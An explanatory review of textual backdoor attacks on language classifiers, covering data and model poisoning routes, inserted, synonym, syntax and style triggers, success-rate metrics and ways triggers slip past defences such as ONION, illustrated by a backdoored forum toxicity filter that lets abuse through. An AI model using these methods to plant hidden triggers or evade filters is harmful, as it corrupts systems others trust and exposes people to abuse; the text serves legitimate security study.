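# Design goals for hidden triggers in text backdoors: preserved meaning, no visible abnormality, and evasion of content filters

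## What a textual backdoor is and what its trigger must do

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. On all other input, the model behaves normally. In a textual backdoor, the model processes language and the trigger is a feature of the text, such as an odd character, a word, a whole sentence, a grammatical pattern or a writing style. The idea came from image recognition. BadNets, an early attack on image classifiers, added a small square to some of the training pictures so that the model learned to misclassify any picture containing that square.

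A web forum might run every new comment through a toxicity classifier, a model that labels text "toxic" or "not toxic", and hide the comments labelled toxic. An attacker who has planted a backdoor in this classifier can get an abusive comment published by working the trigger into it, which makes the model return "not toxic", the attacker's target label. Without the trigger, the classifier still blocks the same abuse and lets polite comments through, so the forum's staff have no reason to doubt it. Toxic-comment detection is a common test case in this literature. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) attacks it along with machine translation and question answering.

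*A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (Sheng, Han and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes backdoor attacks from two similar kinds of attack, ordinary data poisoning and adversarial attacks. Ordinary data poisoning also corrupts the training data, but it aims to make the model perform badly, which the owner is likely to notice. An adversarial attack does not interfere with training. The attacker looks for a small change to a particular input that makes a trained model err, and the change varies from input to input. A backdoor attacker chooses the trigger in advance and can reuse it on any text.

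### How a backdoor gets in

One way to plant a backdoor is through the training data. *BITE* (Gupta, Yan and Ren, 2022) points out that developers often take text from unverified sources, such as dataset hubs, Wikipedia or Twitter. An attacker can contribute to all of these. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who knows nothing about the architecture or weights of the victim's model and controls less than 3% of its training data. The attacker puts poisoned samples, texts that carry the trigger and teach the backdoor, on websites and waits for the developer's crawler to collect them. At a rate of 3%, which would be 3,000 comments in a training set of 100,000, their backdoors worked on at least 97% of triggered comments.

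An attacker can also plant the backdoor in the model itself. Training a large language model from scratch is expensive, so most developers download one that is already trained and adapt it to their task. Zhang's *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* describes an adversary who forges such a model, lures a victim into reusing it and activates the hidden function later. This attacker has more freedom than one who can only supply data because, as Sheng and colleagues note, they can also change the model's structure and training process. But the victim usually trains the downloaded model further on data the attacker has never seen, and the backdoor has to survive that. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023), attackers in this position build the backdoor with substitute datasets and try to make it outlast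 the victim's training.

Attacks also differ in how they label the poisoned samples. In the forum case, the simplest attack would add the trigger to abusive comments and falsely label them "not toxic". In a clean-label attack, every label is correct. The poisoned samples are harmless comments that contain the trigger and are labeled "not toxic", and the model learns to associate the trigger with that label. Gupta and colleagues study only clean-label attacks, with 1% of the training data poisoned, partly because these attacks still work if a defender relabels the data.

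### The training objective

Whichever route the attacker takes, the result is a model that has learned two things at once. Surveys write this as one optimisation problem. In slightly simplified notation:

$$\theta_p = \arg\min_{\theta}\left[\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{clean}}} L(f(x;\theta),\,y) \;+\; \sum_{(x^*,t)\in D_{\text{poison}}} L(f(x^*;\theta),\,t)\right]$$

θ is the model's weights, and f(x; θ) is its output on text x. The loss L grows as the output departs from the wanted label. That label is the true one, y, in the clean sum and the attacker's target, t, in the poisoned sum, where the text x* contains the trigger. Training adjusts the weights to keep the total low, which requires low loss both on ordinary comments with their true labels and on triggered comments labeled "not toxic".

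When an attacker only supplies data, the victim unknowingly carries out this minimisation by training as usual on a mixed dataset.

The two sums can both be small because the trigger hardly ever occurs in the clean data, so the model can learn it as an exception without losing anything else it has learned. If the trigger were the word "the", every toxic comment containing "the" in the clean data would counteract the backdoor during training. Sheng and colleagues ask for a trigger that is rare in normal use to prevent false triggering, in which ordinary text sets off the backdoor by accident.

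A backdoor can alter attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs the words of a text against each other. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, found that when the trigger was present, some of the units that compute attention in a backdoored model shifted their focus from a meaningful word such as "brilliant" to the trigger word. Removing such units improved accuracy on triggered text.

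### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Two scores correspond to the two sums. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs that the backdoored model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the output the attacker wants.

Suppose the forum tests its classifier on 1,000 comments, 800 harmless and 200 toxic. A model without a backdoor classifies 760 of the harmless and 180 of the toxic comments correctly, an accuracy of 94%. The backdoored model gets 758 and 178 right, so its clean accuracy is 93.6%, and the 0.4-point gap is too small to raise suspicion. When the attacker adds the trigger to the 200 toxic comments, the backdoored model labels 190 of them "not toxic", an attack success rate (ASR) of 95%.

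ASR depends on which inputs are counted. Gupta and colleagues count only test inputs whose true label differs from the target label, which in the forum case means only toxic comments. Li and colleagues define ASR more loosely, as successes divided by the attacker's total trials, and Sheng and colleagues list the stricter measure separately, as label flip rate. If someone put the trigger into all 1,000 comments and counted every "not toxic" label as a success, a model without a backdoor would score 78%, because it labels 760 harmless comments correctly and misses 20 toxic ones. Even under the strict count it would score 10%, because it misses 20 of the 200 toxic comments. An ASR is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which inputs were counted and how an untampered model performs on the same triggered text.

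Clean performance is also measured in different ways. *BadNL* (Chen, Salem and colleagues, 2020) defines it as agreement between the backdoored model and a reference model trained on clean data, whether or not the reference model is right. For toxic comments, Li and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks toxic comments above harmless ones. All of these measures test whether a developer who checks the model on held-out data before deployment would notice a problem.

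### Kinds of trigger

Researchers classify triggers by the part of the text that changes. A film review in *BadNL* illustrates most of these types: "Manages to be original, even though it rips off many of its ideas."

- Character: one letter of "ideas" changes, gives way to a lookalike from another alphabet, or gains a neighbour that takes up no space on the screen.
- Inserted word: a fixed word turns up in the review, whether or not it fits there.
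- Inserted sentence: a complete extra sentence, a proverb for instance, follows the review.
- Synonym choice: "ideas" becomes "concepts" or "notions".
- Syntax: the sentence takes a prescribed grammatical form, such as an unusual tense or an opening clause with "when".
- Style: the whole review reads like the Bible or like a poem, with the same verdict on the film.

Trigger categories vary slightly between papers. Cheng and colleagues use three levels (character, word and sentence), while *BDMMT* (2023), a paper on detecting triggered inputs, adds style as a fourth. A coarser division into inserted and rewriting triggers is more useful here. An inserted trigger is added to a text whose other words stay the same. A rewriting trigger lies in the wording, syntax or style of the whole sentence, so a person or program has to rewrite the sentence to produce it. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) make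 nearly the same distinction between "fixed-token" and "sentence-pattern" triggers. They judge that fixed tokens are easy to identify and filter, while syntax and style triggers don't suit every original text and may shift its meaning.

### The three requirements

By the early 2020s, a high ASR was no longer hard to get. With invisible characters as the trigger, Chen and colleagues reported success rates of 99.9%, 99.3% and 100% on three review datasets, while performance on clean data fell by 0.1% on two of them and rose by 1.5% on the third. Gupta and colleagues left attacks that insert a fixed word or sentence out of their comparison, explaining that such attacks reach a saturated ASR without regard for context and make no attempt at stealth. It remained unclear whether a backdoor could work as well with a trigger that nobody notices.

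In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) turned this into design goals. They treat ASR and normal model performance as basic requirements and add what they call advanced goals, which their own attack pursues by rewriting sentences in a chosen style. They object that triggers made of added words or phrases distort the sentence's meaning, make its language perceivably abnormal, and are vulnerable to potential defences. A trigger must therefore preserve the text's harmful meaning, leave almost no abnormality that a detection algorithm could exploit, and evade defences that rely on the strong correlation between particular trigger words and the model's errors.

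Pan and colleagues define that last goal more narrowly than "evading content filters" suggests. In their abstract, they claim to evade backdoor defences that look for a suspicious word that always comes with the same mistake. They don't mention content filters, which are automatic steps that block or flag harmful text, from word lists to trained classifiers. Extending the goal to these filters is reasonable, because real systems do screen text before it reaches a model. Li and colleagues ran into a related problem. Their lookalike letters left a text perfectly readable, but checkers that search collected data for misspelled words would flag it. They developed their other attack, which uses fluent generated sentences as triggers, to get past such checks.

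The forum in this example has two content filters. One is the backdoored classifier, which the trigger defeats because the classifier learned during training to accept comments that contain the trigger. The other is a word list that the forum runs before the classifier. The list has no backdoor, so it blocks an abusive comment containing a listed slur whether or not the trigger is present.

Before Pan and colleagues' paper, *BadNL* had already listed four principles: effectiveness, utility (no loss on the original task), stealthiness (which included preserved semantics) and generalization across models. *Mind the Style of Text!* (2021) had also described style as a trigger. Later, Cheng and colleagues grouped meaning, fluency and evasion of defences under stealthiness and added "validity", the similarity between a text before and after the trigger is inserted. They added it because a trigger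 that changes the text too much may shift the meaning and make the attack look more effective than it is. For example, if the trigger makes a toxic comment harmless, "not toxic" is the correct label, and a classifier could give it without a backdoor.

Preserving meaning is much harder in text than in images. Changing a few pixels in the corner of a photograph doesn't affect the object in it. Text is discrete and has no equivalent unimportant region. Chen and colleagues note that adding one letter turns "not" into "knot", which may reverse the meaning of a sentence.

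### Two moments of inspection

Whether a trigger is hidden depends on who is looking and when. In a footnote, Gupta and colleagues define stealthiness from the standpoint of ordinary model developers, who will probably read some of the training data to check its quality and some of the test data to check that it is valid. A text backdoor therefore risks detection both when someone reviews the training data and when triggered text reaches the deployed system. The three requirements apply differently in each case.

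A reviewer who reads 200 of the forum's 100,000 training comments at random will see about six of the 3,000 poisoned ones. If the attacker used false labels, those six are abusive comments marked "not toxic", and preserving their meaning works against the attacker because clear abuse makes the wrong label easier to spot. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) names mislabelling, along with conspicuous triggers, as a main reason why most existing attacks aren't subtle and why human annotators could flag and filter them. If the attacker used clean labels, the six are polite comments correctly marked "not toxic". They have no harmful meaning to preserve, so the trigger only has to leave them polite. Gupta and colleagues score whether the label still fits separately, as label consistency, and also measure how suspicious poisoned samples appear when mixed with clean ones.

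At this stage, but not later, programs can use the whole labeled dataset to count how often each word occurs under each label. A word that occurs under "not toxic" far more often than chance allows will stand out, even if every comment reads naturally.

The deployed system receives the text alone, without a label. The harmful meaning must now survive, because the attacker wants other people to read the abuse as abuse. The trigger must also survive any changes the system first makes to its input, such as removing strange characters or correcting spelling, and the text must pass any filter that stands before the model. There may also be checks after the model. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (Wei et al., 2026) tests its attack against defences that inspect the input and others that inspect the output.

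A forum that downloads a tampered model cannot review the training data, because the poisoned samples stayed on the attacker's computer. It can examine only the model's weights and behaviour. A clumsy trigger is less risky for the attacker in this case, because nobody sees it until it is used. The same trigger may be reckless in poisoned data that the forum can inspect, so calling a trigger stealthy means little without specifying the observer. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), which takes its input measurements from image research, recommends that researchers specify whether they looked for traces in the input, the model's internal features, its parameters or the behaviour of defences. It also recommends reporting the attack's success rate, so that an attack that hardly ever works does not count as stealthy merely because it leaves hardly any trace.

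## Keeping the harmful meaning intact

An attacker who gets a comment past the forum's classifier gains something only if readers still take it as abuse. If adding the trigger turns an insult into a vague remark about nobody in particular, the classifier is right to pass it, but a test that only counts "not toxic" outputs would still record a success. Gupta and colleagues therefore check label consistency, arguing that without this check the counted successes may not mean anything.

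### General meaning and the label

A trigger can damage a text's general meaning, which covers its subject and all its claims, or the property its label depends on, such as the sentiment of a film review or the toxicity of a comment. It can damage either one without affecting the other.

Gupta and colleagues show what a syntax attack did to two film reviews. The first, "A trashy, exploitative, thoroughly unpleasant experience", became "When he found it, it was unpleasant." Most of the criticism is gone and it is unclear who "he" is, but the sentence is still negative. The second review conceded that John Leguizamo may be a dramatic actor, "just not in this movie". It became "If Mr. Leguizamo can be a dramatic actor, he can be a comedian." The complaint about the film is gone, so a classifier that labels the new sentence "positive" is not clearly wrong.

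The attacker on the forum wants to keep both the comment's toxicity and its specific meaning. If an insult aimed at one person becomes an insult aimed at another, the comment is still toxic but no longer does what the attacker wanted. But whether the classifier was wrong to let the comment through depends only on its toxicity.

### Similarity scores

Most studies measure meaning automatically. A sentence encoder, a neural network trained for this purpose, turns each text into a long list of numbers called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings should get embeddings that point in similar directions. If **u** is the embedding of the original and **v** that of the triggered version, their cosine similarity is

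$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})=\frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

The value is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Chen and colleagues convert the angle into a different score:

$$\text{sim}(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})=1-\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}\right)$$

On this scale, vectors at right angles score 0.5 instead of 0, and a cosine of 0.5 becomes 0.67. The encoder also affects the score. Chen and colleagues use Sentence-BERT, while Cheng and colleagues use the Universal Sentence Encoder in their benchmark. A similarity of 0.8 in one paper may therefore not be equivalent to 0.8 in another.

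A bigger weakness is that the score covers the whole text, whereas the label may depend on one word. If a reviewer writes that a film is not worth seeing and the trigger removes "not", the verdict reverses. But the topic and almost all the words stay the same, so the score may fall only slightly.

Automatic scores can also understate how well a trigger preserves meaning. When Chen and colleagues scored their triggers automatically, character triggers scored lowest, even the invisible ones. They suggest that the encoder cannot map a word containing a strange character to any meaning and discards it. They then asked ten crowd workers to rate 100 pairs of texts for each of seven triggers, from 0 for a significant change of meaning to 2 for none. The workers rated the invisible characters highest. They also rated context-aware replacement words far above a fixed word inserted regardless of context,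 though the automatic measure had scored both kinds highly.

Paraphrase scores are an alternative. *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021) uses BERTScore, which matches the words of one text to the most similar words of the other, taking context into account. *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* (2023) also uses the name BERTScore, but for a similarity computed with Sentence-BERT. Paraphrase scores can also miss lost content. In *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison*, a syntax attack that turned "routine, harmless diversion and little else" into "If it's routine, it's not there" scored 0.911 on ParaScore, slightly higher than the 0.906 for an attack whose rewrite kept the point.

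### Why added sentences score higher than rewrites

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023) compared several triggers on one scale in *Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers in NLP*. In their own attack, the language model GPT-2 writes a sentence to follow each text, and this sentence serves as the trigger, so every text has a different one. The classifier also learns during training to ignore a sentence generated for some other text.

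They used the Universal Sentence Encoder to compute the cosine similarity between original and triggered test texts from AG's News (news topics), SST-2 (film reviews) and OLID (offensive posts).

| Trigger | AG's News | SST-2 | OLID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym choice | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Syntax | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Generated sentence, GPT-2 unchanged | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Generated sentence, GPT-2 trained for the attack | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

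The gap arises because Zhou and colleagues' attack adds a generated sentence after the original text and leaves that text whole, while the other two attacks replace or rearrange the original words. To the film review "No movement, no yuks, not much of anything," their attack added "No one is going to stop." The synonym attack turned the review into "Hey motion, hey yuks, not a of cosmos", which loses two negations and most of the sense. The syntax attack produced "When he got no movement, he had no idea."

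If this explanation is right, the high scores come from leaving the original text intact and have little to do with making each trigger unique. An attack that inserts a rare nonsense word should score well for the same reason. Zhou and colleagues test such an attack elsewhere in the paper but leave it out of the similarity comparison.

Training GPT-2 for the attack raised ASR on all three datasets. On the film reviews, ASR rose from 89.8% to 93.8%, while similarity fell from 0.82 to 0.79. Similarity did not change on the other two. The synonym and syntax attacks had lower similarity, but their success rates were still roughly four to six points higher, between 98% and 100%.

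These scores don't show whether the original labels still fit the altered texts. An added sentence can soften or contradict the text before it, and Zhou and colleagues support their claim about meaning with the similarity score and a few examples, without a human check of the labels. In their OLID experiment, the target label was "offensive", so the attacker wanted harmless posts flagged, the opposite of the forum case. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether abusive posts would stay abusive with the trigger added.

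### Asking people for the label

The direct test is to show people the triggered text and ask them to label it. Gupta and colleagues had people label 60 triggered film reviews for each attack and compared those labels with the originals'. In a separate test, annotators rated 30 reviews per attack for similarity of meaning, from 1 (unrelated) to 3 (same meaning).

| Attack | Label kept | Meaning (1 to 3) | ASR |
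|---|---|---|---|
| Bible style | 80% | 2.11 | 17.0% |
| Syntax | 62% | 1.84 | 30.9% |
| BITE (their own, word changes) | 78% | 2.21 | 62.8% |

The gap between 80% and 78% amounts to about one review in 60, so the style attack and BITE preserve labels about equally well. The syntax attack did badly at 62%, which is not far above the roughly 50% that annotators would get by guessing between two labels.

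BITE rejected any word change that took the sentence's cosine similarity below 0.9, partly to preserve the label. The annotators still disagreed with the original label in 22% of cases. This doesn't conclusively show that the threshold fails, because BITE makes several changes to a review and small shifts may add up. Some annotators may also have disagreed with the original label before anyone changed the text.

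Annotators found that the syntax attack had lost the label in 38% of reviews, yet the backdoored model gave the attacker's label on only 30.9% (last column of the table). Every one of the attack's "successes" could therefore have been a correct classification. The same is true of the style attack, which lost the label in 20% of reviews and had an ASR of 17.0%. The two groups of reviews are unlikely to overlap so completely, and 60 reviews is a small sample. The doubt is much smaller for BITE, because about 41% of all reviews would remain real errors even if every review that lost its label counted as a success.

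*Kallima* (2022) reports a "label consistency rate" from human annotators, which is much higher for clean-label attacks than for attacks with false labels, as expected. The rate measures whether training texts match their labels, so a low rate for a false-label attack does not show whether the trigger damaged the text.

### When a clean model makes the same mistake

A rewritten text can keep its label and still mislead a classifier that has no backdoor. Sentences in a biblical style or a stilted grammatical pattern differ from ordinary training data, and classifiers make more errors on unfamiliar text. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, argue that these errors have nothing to do with the trigger and that the attack success rate (ASR) wrongly counts them as effects of the backdoor.

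Their remedy is a control. They train one model on the partly poisoned data and another on clean data, then run both on the same triggered test texts. The attack success rate difference (ASRD) is

$$\text{ASRD}=\left|\,\text{ASR}(f_p,T_p)-\text{ASR}(f_c,T_p)\,\right|$$

where $f_p$ is the poisoned model, $f_c$ the clean one and $T_p$ the set of triggered texts. The bars make the result positive whichever model scores higher, so a reader should also check that the poisoned model is the one ahead.

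The table gives their results for BERT, a widely used language model. The differences are calculated from the two success rates. HateSpeech is a set of forum posts.

| Trigger | Dataset | Clean model | Poisoned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | SST-2 | 8.92% | 100% | 91.08 |
| Inserted word | OLID | 8.24% | 100% | 91.76 |
| Syntax | SST-2 | 25.46% | 98.18% | 72.72 |
| Syntax | OLID | 3.76% | 99.19% | 95.43 |
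| Syntax | AG's News | 6.02% | 94.09% | 88.07 |
| Bible style | SST-2 | 79.98% | 94.70% | 14.72 |
| Bible style | HateSpeech | 89.55% | 90.67% | 1.12 |
| Bible style | AG's News | 83.27% | 97.64% | 14.37 |

Plain attack success rate (ASR) is nearly accurate for inserted-word triggers, but most of the apparent success of style triggers occurs without any backdoor. Across four styles and three models, the difference between success rates with and without the backdoor on HateSpeech never exceeds 4.6 points. Shen and colleagues dropped that dataset from their later experiments because they did not consider the result a backdoor attack.

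They make the same criticism of syntax triggers, but with weaker evidence. The criticism holds for the film reviews, especially with the LSTM, an older type of network, where the clean model already gave the attacker's label to 47.59% of the texts. On the other two datasets, the clean models gave that label to between 3% and 7% of the texts, and on OLID the syntax trigger had a larger difference than the inserted word.

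The style figures need some caution. Gupta and colleagues also rewrote SST-2 reviews in Bible style and tested them on BERT, and even their backdoored model gave the attacker's label on only 17.0% of them. A clean model seems unlikely to reach 80% on comparable texts. The two teams may have generated different rewrites, chosen different target labels or counted different inputs. Shen and colleagues also list identical differences for all four styles in their summary, although the underlying success rates differ. A control is still needed, but the size of the correction for style triggers is uncertain.

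The two papers' results are more consistent for the syntax trigger on film reviews. Shen and colleagues' clean BERT scored 25.46%, and Gupta and colleagues' backdoored model scored 30.9% after a clean-label attack on 1% of the data. If the first figure carried over to the second experiment, the backdoor would account for only about five percentage points.

Shen and colleagues trace the clean model's errors to unfamiliar text and changed labels. Using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model, they classed 21.1% of the style-transferred SST-2 test texts as unlike the training data. To find changed labels, they used a method designed to detect mislabelled training examples, then read the candidates. One poetry-style rewrite was "this is the great work of polanski", which the attacker labelled "positive", as any competent classifier would.

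### A worked example

Suppose an attacker rewrites 1,000 toxic comments to carry a syntax trigger. The poisoned classifier passes 900 of them, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 90%. A clean classifier, trained on the same data without the poisoned samples, passes 250, or 25%. The difference is 65 percentage points.

Now suppose that human judges read the rewrites and find that 150 are no longer toxic. Passing those is correct, so they should leave the count altogether. If both classifiers pass all 150, the figures become:

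| | All 1,000 rewrites | 150 now harmless | 850 still toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model passes | 900 | 150 | 750 |
| Clean model passes | 250 | 150 | 100 |
| Difference | 650 (65 points) | 0 | 650 (76.5 points) |

On the 850 comments that are still toxic, ASR is 750 out of 850, or 88.2%, and the clean model passes 11.8%. The difference rises from 65 points to about 76 because the 150 harmless comments had already cancelled out in the subtraction, so removing them only shrinks the total. Subtracting another 15 points from the original 65 would count them twice.

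They don't always cancel out. If the clean model had blocked all 150, perhaps because a few rude words remained, it would have passed 250 of the toxic comments, and the difference would shrink to 500 out of 850, or 58.8 points. An evaluator can't distinguish these cases using only the two models' totals, and has to know which texts the judges rejected and how each model handled them.

The attacker cares more about how many abusive comments get published. In the case shown in the table, 750 of 1,000 attempts succeeded, a yield of 75%. A clean classifier would have let 100 of those comments through anyway, but why a comment passed makes no difference to the attacker or the people it insults. This is the best argument for continuing to report plain ASR, which measures the damage more directly, provided that the texts are still harmful. ASRD estimates how much of that damage the poisoning caused.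 Shen and colleagues accept that an attack may work both as a backdoor and as an adversarial attack. They ask anyone who presents it as a backdoor to report ASRD, and anyone who presents it as an adversarial attack to compare it with other adversarial attacks.

### Whether later studies use the correction

The correction does not appear to have become standard. Zhou and colleagues report plain ASR a year later, as do *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) and *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026). *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) describes accuracy on clean inputs and ASR as the two common metrics.

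*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) adopts a partial correction, counting an attack as successful only if the backdoored model classified the input correctly before the trigger was added. On the forum, this would exclude abusive comments that the classifier misses anyway. It would still count a comment that the classifier blocks in its original wording but passes after an awkward rewrite, even if a clean classifier would pass the same rewrite. It would also count a rewrite that is no longer abusive.

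## Triggers made by rewriting a sentence

Early text backdoors relied on triggers that a defender could find and delete. If an attacker inserts the same odd word into every poisoned sample, deleting that word from incoming text disables the backdoor. ONION, a defence from 2020, does this without knowing the trigger. It drops any word whose removal makes the text much more probable under a language model, so it is likely to catch a nonsense syllable in the middle of a film review. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) ran ONION in front of a backdoored BERT whose trigger was an inserted rare word, and ASR on film reviews fell from 100% to 40.3%.

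Zhang and colleagues had a language model write natural sentences around their trigger words. This does not solve the attacker's problem because, as Qi and colleagues point out, the same words still appear in every poisoned sample.

A rewriting trigger does not need a fixed string. *Hidden Killer* turns "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure", where the opening clause is the trigger. Deleting "when" would make the sentence worse, so ONION is unlikely to remove it. With ONION applied, ASR fell only from 98.2% to 98.0%. A defender can still paraphrase every text before classifying it, but in the same tests this made the classifier markedly less accurate on ordinary reviews.

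Fanchao Qi of Tsinghua University was first author on three 2021 papers that tried making triggers by rewriting sentences. One used synonyms, one used syntax and one used style.

### One review, rewritten

*Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) shows how several attacks changed one short film review. The rewrites in the table come from that paper, except the synonym version, which is an illustration.

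| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | ... routine, harmless diversion and little else. |
| Synonyms | ... ordinary, innocent distraction and little more. |
| Syntax | If it's routine, it's not there. |
| Bible style, style-transfer model | Routine in their way, harmless diversions and little ones; |
| Tweet style, style-transfer model | ... routine, harmless diversion and little else. |
| Bible style, large language model | Lo, the routine, a mere diversion, lacking in substance. |
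| Tweet style, large language model | Total snooze. Just a mindless diversion, nothing more. #Boring |

The original is mildly dismissive, and the synonym version keeps that tone. The syntax version no longer seems to be about a film. The style-transfer model's tweet is identical to the original, so it contains no trigger for a classifier to learn. The large language model's tweet changes the mild dismissal to contempt.

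### Synonyms that work as a combination

*Turn the Combination Lock* (Qi, Yao and colleagues, 2021) describes a synonym trigger whose substitutions vary. Always swapping a word for the same rare synonym would bring back the fixed string. A second neural network, the trigger inserter, replaces each word or leaves it alone. It trains together with the victim model and adjusts its choices until the victim gives the target label. The choices depend on context. In the news data, "says" became "speaks" in one item and "utters" in another.

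The lock in the title stands for the sentence, with each word as a digit. The attack allows at most five substitutes per word, so a review with six replaceable words has up to 6⁶ = 46,656 versions, counting the original words. A defender who bans one substitute still leaves five-sixths of those versions available.

The victim model seems to learn the inserter's pattern of word choices across several words. A comparison attack that always chose the least frequent of the same candidate words reached an ASR of only 55.2% on film reviews, against 97.2% for the learned combinations. ASR also rose with the number of replaced words, from a little over 75% with a few replacements to nearly 100% with many, so this trigger is poorly suited to very short comments.

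As tested, the attack also requires control over the victim model's training, because the inserter depends on feedback from that model. It therefore better suits an attacker who supplies a forum with a finished classifier than one who can only post comments for a crawler to collect.

The choice of dictionary makes the attack worse at preserving meaning. The substitutes come from HowNet, a hand-built resource that breaks down the senses of more than 100,000 English and Chinese words into basic units of meaning. The attack treats words with the same units as interchangeable, which is a looser standard than ordinary synonymy. In one news item, Microsoft's "years" of legal wrangling became "weeks". In another, "stock options" became "load keys". In a film review, "almost gags on its own gore" became "practically gags around its own gore", which keeps the reviewer's judgment but uses the wrong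 preposition.

Qi and colleagues also tried WordNet, which lists synonyms directly. The attack success rate on film reviews dropped to 92.1%, and they attribute HowNet's advantage to its larger number of substitutes. HowNet's looser substitutes helped the attack but probably harmed the meaning, though they did not measure how well either dictionary preserved it.

### A rare sentence pattern

*Hidden Killer* uses a sentence's grammatical structure as the trigger. A paraphrasing network called SCPN rewrites a sentence to fit a template, which specifies only the top two levels of that structure. The template Qi and colleagues chose consists of a subordinate clause, a comma, a subject and a predicate. About one of the 6,920 film reviews in the training set already had this form.

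To see how much a trigger's rarity in clean data matters, Qi and colleagues trained BERT with six different templates.

| Template's share of clean reviews | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 32.16% | 88.90% | 86.64% |
| 17.20% | 94.23% | 89.72% |
| 5.60% | 95.01% | 90.15% |
| 1.40% | 95.37% | 89.23% |
| 0.02% | 95.80% | 89.82% |
| 0.01% | 96.94% | 90.35% |

ASR rises at every step as the template gets rarer. The top row's clean accuracy of 86.64% is surprisingly high, because nearly a third of clean reviews have that row's template. A model that had learned only the template would label all of them "positive", including the negative ones, and its clean accuracy would be far lower. The model had probably also learned something else, perhaps a recognisable style in SCPN's paraphrases. The syntax still matters, since ASR fell from 98.2% to 62.0% when the team converted triggered reviews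 to the most common template.

A review seems to lose less of its content when it already contains a subordinate clause. One reviewer called a sequel an improvement "since it doesn't take itself so deadly seriously". SCPN moved that clause to the front, and the review lost only some emphasis. A fragment such as "routine, harmless diversion and little else" has no verb or subordinate clause, so the network has to add both. Even longer reviews can come out garbled. SCPN turned a complaint about a film made with as little wit and professionalism as possible into one that began "As a film made by so little wit" and ended "it was for a slummy Hollywood caper flick".

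The attack also needed far more poisoned data than the forum attacker has had so far. Poisoned samples made up 20% of the training set, or 30% when the victim later trained the model further on clean data. For a forum with 100,000 training comments, 20% is 20,000, compared with 3,000 in Li and colleagues' attack. A person reading one poisoned comment may notice nothing, but a program that counts sentence forms would find an otherwise rare form in a fifth of the comments.

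### Style as the trigger

*Mind the Style of Text!* used a writing style as the trigger instead of a template. STRAP, a style-transfer system built on GPT-2, does the rewriting. It first paraphrases a sentence into neutral wording, then uses a model trained on texts in the target style to rewrite the result. The study tried the styles of Shakespeare, the Bible, Romantic poetry, song lyrics and tweets.

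Before choosing a trigger, the researchers tested how easily BERT could tell reviews rewritten in each style from the originals. It recognised Bible style with 94.7% accuracy and tweet style with 78.4%. As triggers on film reviews, Bible style reached an ASR of 94.7%, tweet style 72.3%, and the other three styles between 91% and 92%. The style BERT recognised most easily was also the most effective trigger. The victim model was also trained to judge whether each sample was poisoned, but this extra task raised the Bible trigger's ASR by only 2.5 points.

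Style transfer tends to bring in subject matter from the texts whose style it imitates. In a film review, "A stunning lyrical work of considerable force and truth" became "a mighty work of the lord, with a mighty work of power and truth", which is still praise but adds a religious reference. The rewriting also softened "shameless sham" to "a shameless device".

The paper says STRAP leaves sentiment unchanged, but it did not have people label the backdoor's rewrites. In a separate experiment without a backdoor, reviews were rewritten until an ordinary classifier got them wrong, and annotators judged that only 49.5% of 200 such rewrites kept the original sentiment. That sample overstates how often rewriting changes sentiment, because a rewrite that reverses a review's verdict is especially likely to change the classifier's answer. The 80% that Gupta and colleagues found for Bible style is a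 fairer estimate. The experiment without a backdoor also supports Shen and colleagues' objection to plain ASR, since an untampered BERT misclassified at least one rewrite of 91.5% of film reviews when the attacker could try up to 50 rewrites of each.

Pan and colleagues developed the same idea in a 2022 study. Their attack, LISM, uses style-transfer models to paraphrase each sentence into the trigger style. They tested it with three styles on five model architectures and three security-critical tasks, against three countermeasures, and concluded that it was effective and stealthy. They argue that it evades word-based defences because the rewritten sentences hardly depend on shared words or phrases.

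How well a style trigger evades filters depends on the style. The Bible rewrites in *Mind the Style of Text!* contain expressions such as "thereof" and "the lord", which few film reviews use. If enough poisoned samples share these expressions, a program can find them by counting, as it can with an inserted word. A style that differs mainly in sentence rhythm or formality would be harder to detect this way.

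### Results with false labels

The 2021 papers all tested the same size of BERT, so their results can be roughly compared. The tests of synonym and syntax triggers used abusive posts from OLID, while the tests of style triggers used posts from HateSpeech. The target label was always the harmless one, as in the forum example.

| Trigger | Texts | ASR | Clean accuracy | Accuracy without a backdoor |
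|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Film reviews | 97.2% | 88.6% | 90.3% |
| Synonyms | Abusive posts | 97.1% | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| Synonyms | News topics | 99.6% | 92.0% | 93.1% |
| Syntax | Film reviews | 98.2% | 90.9% | 92.2% |
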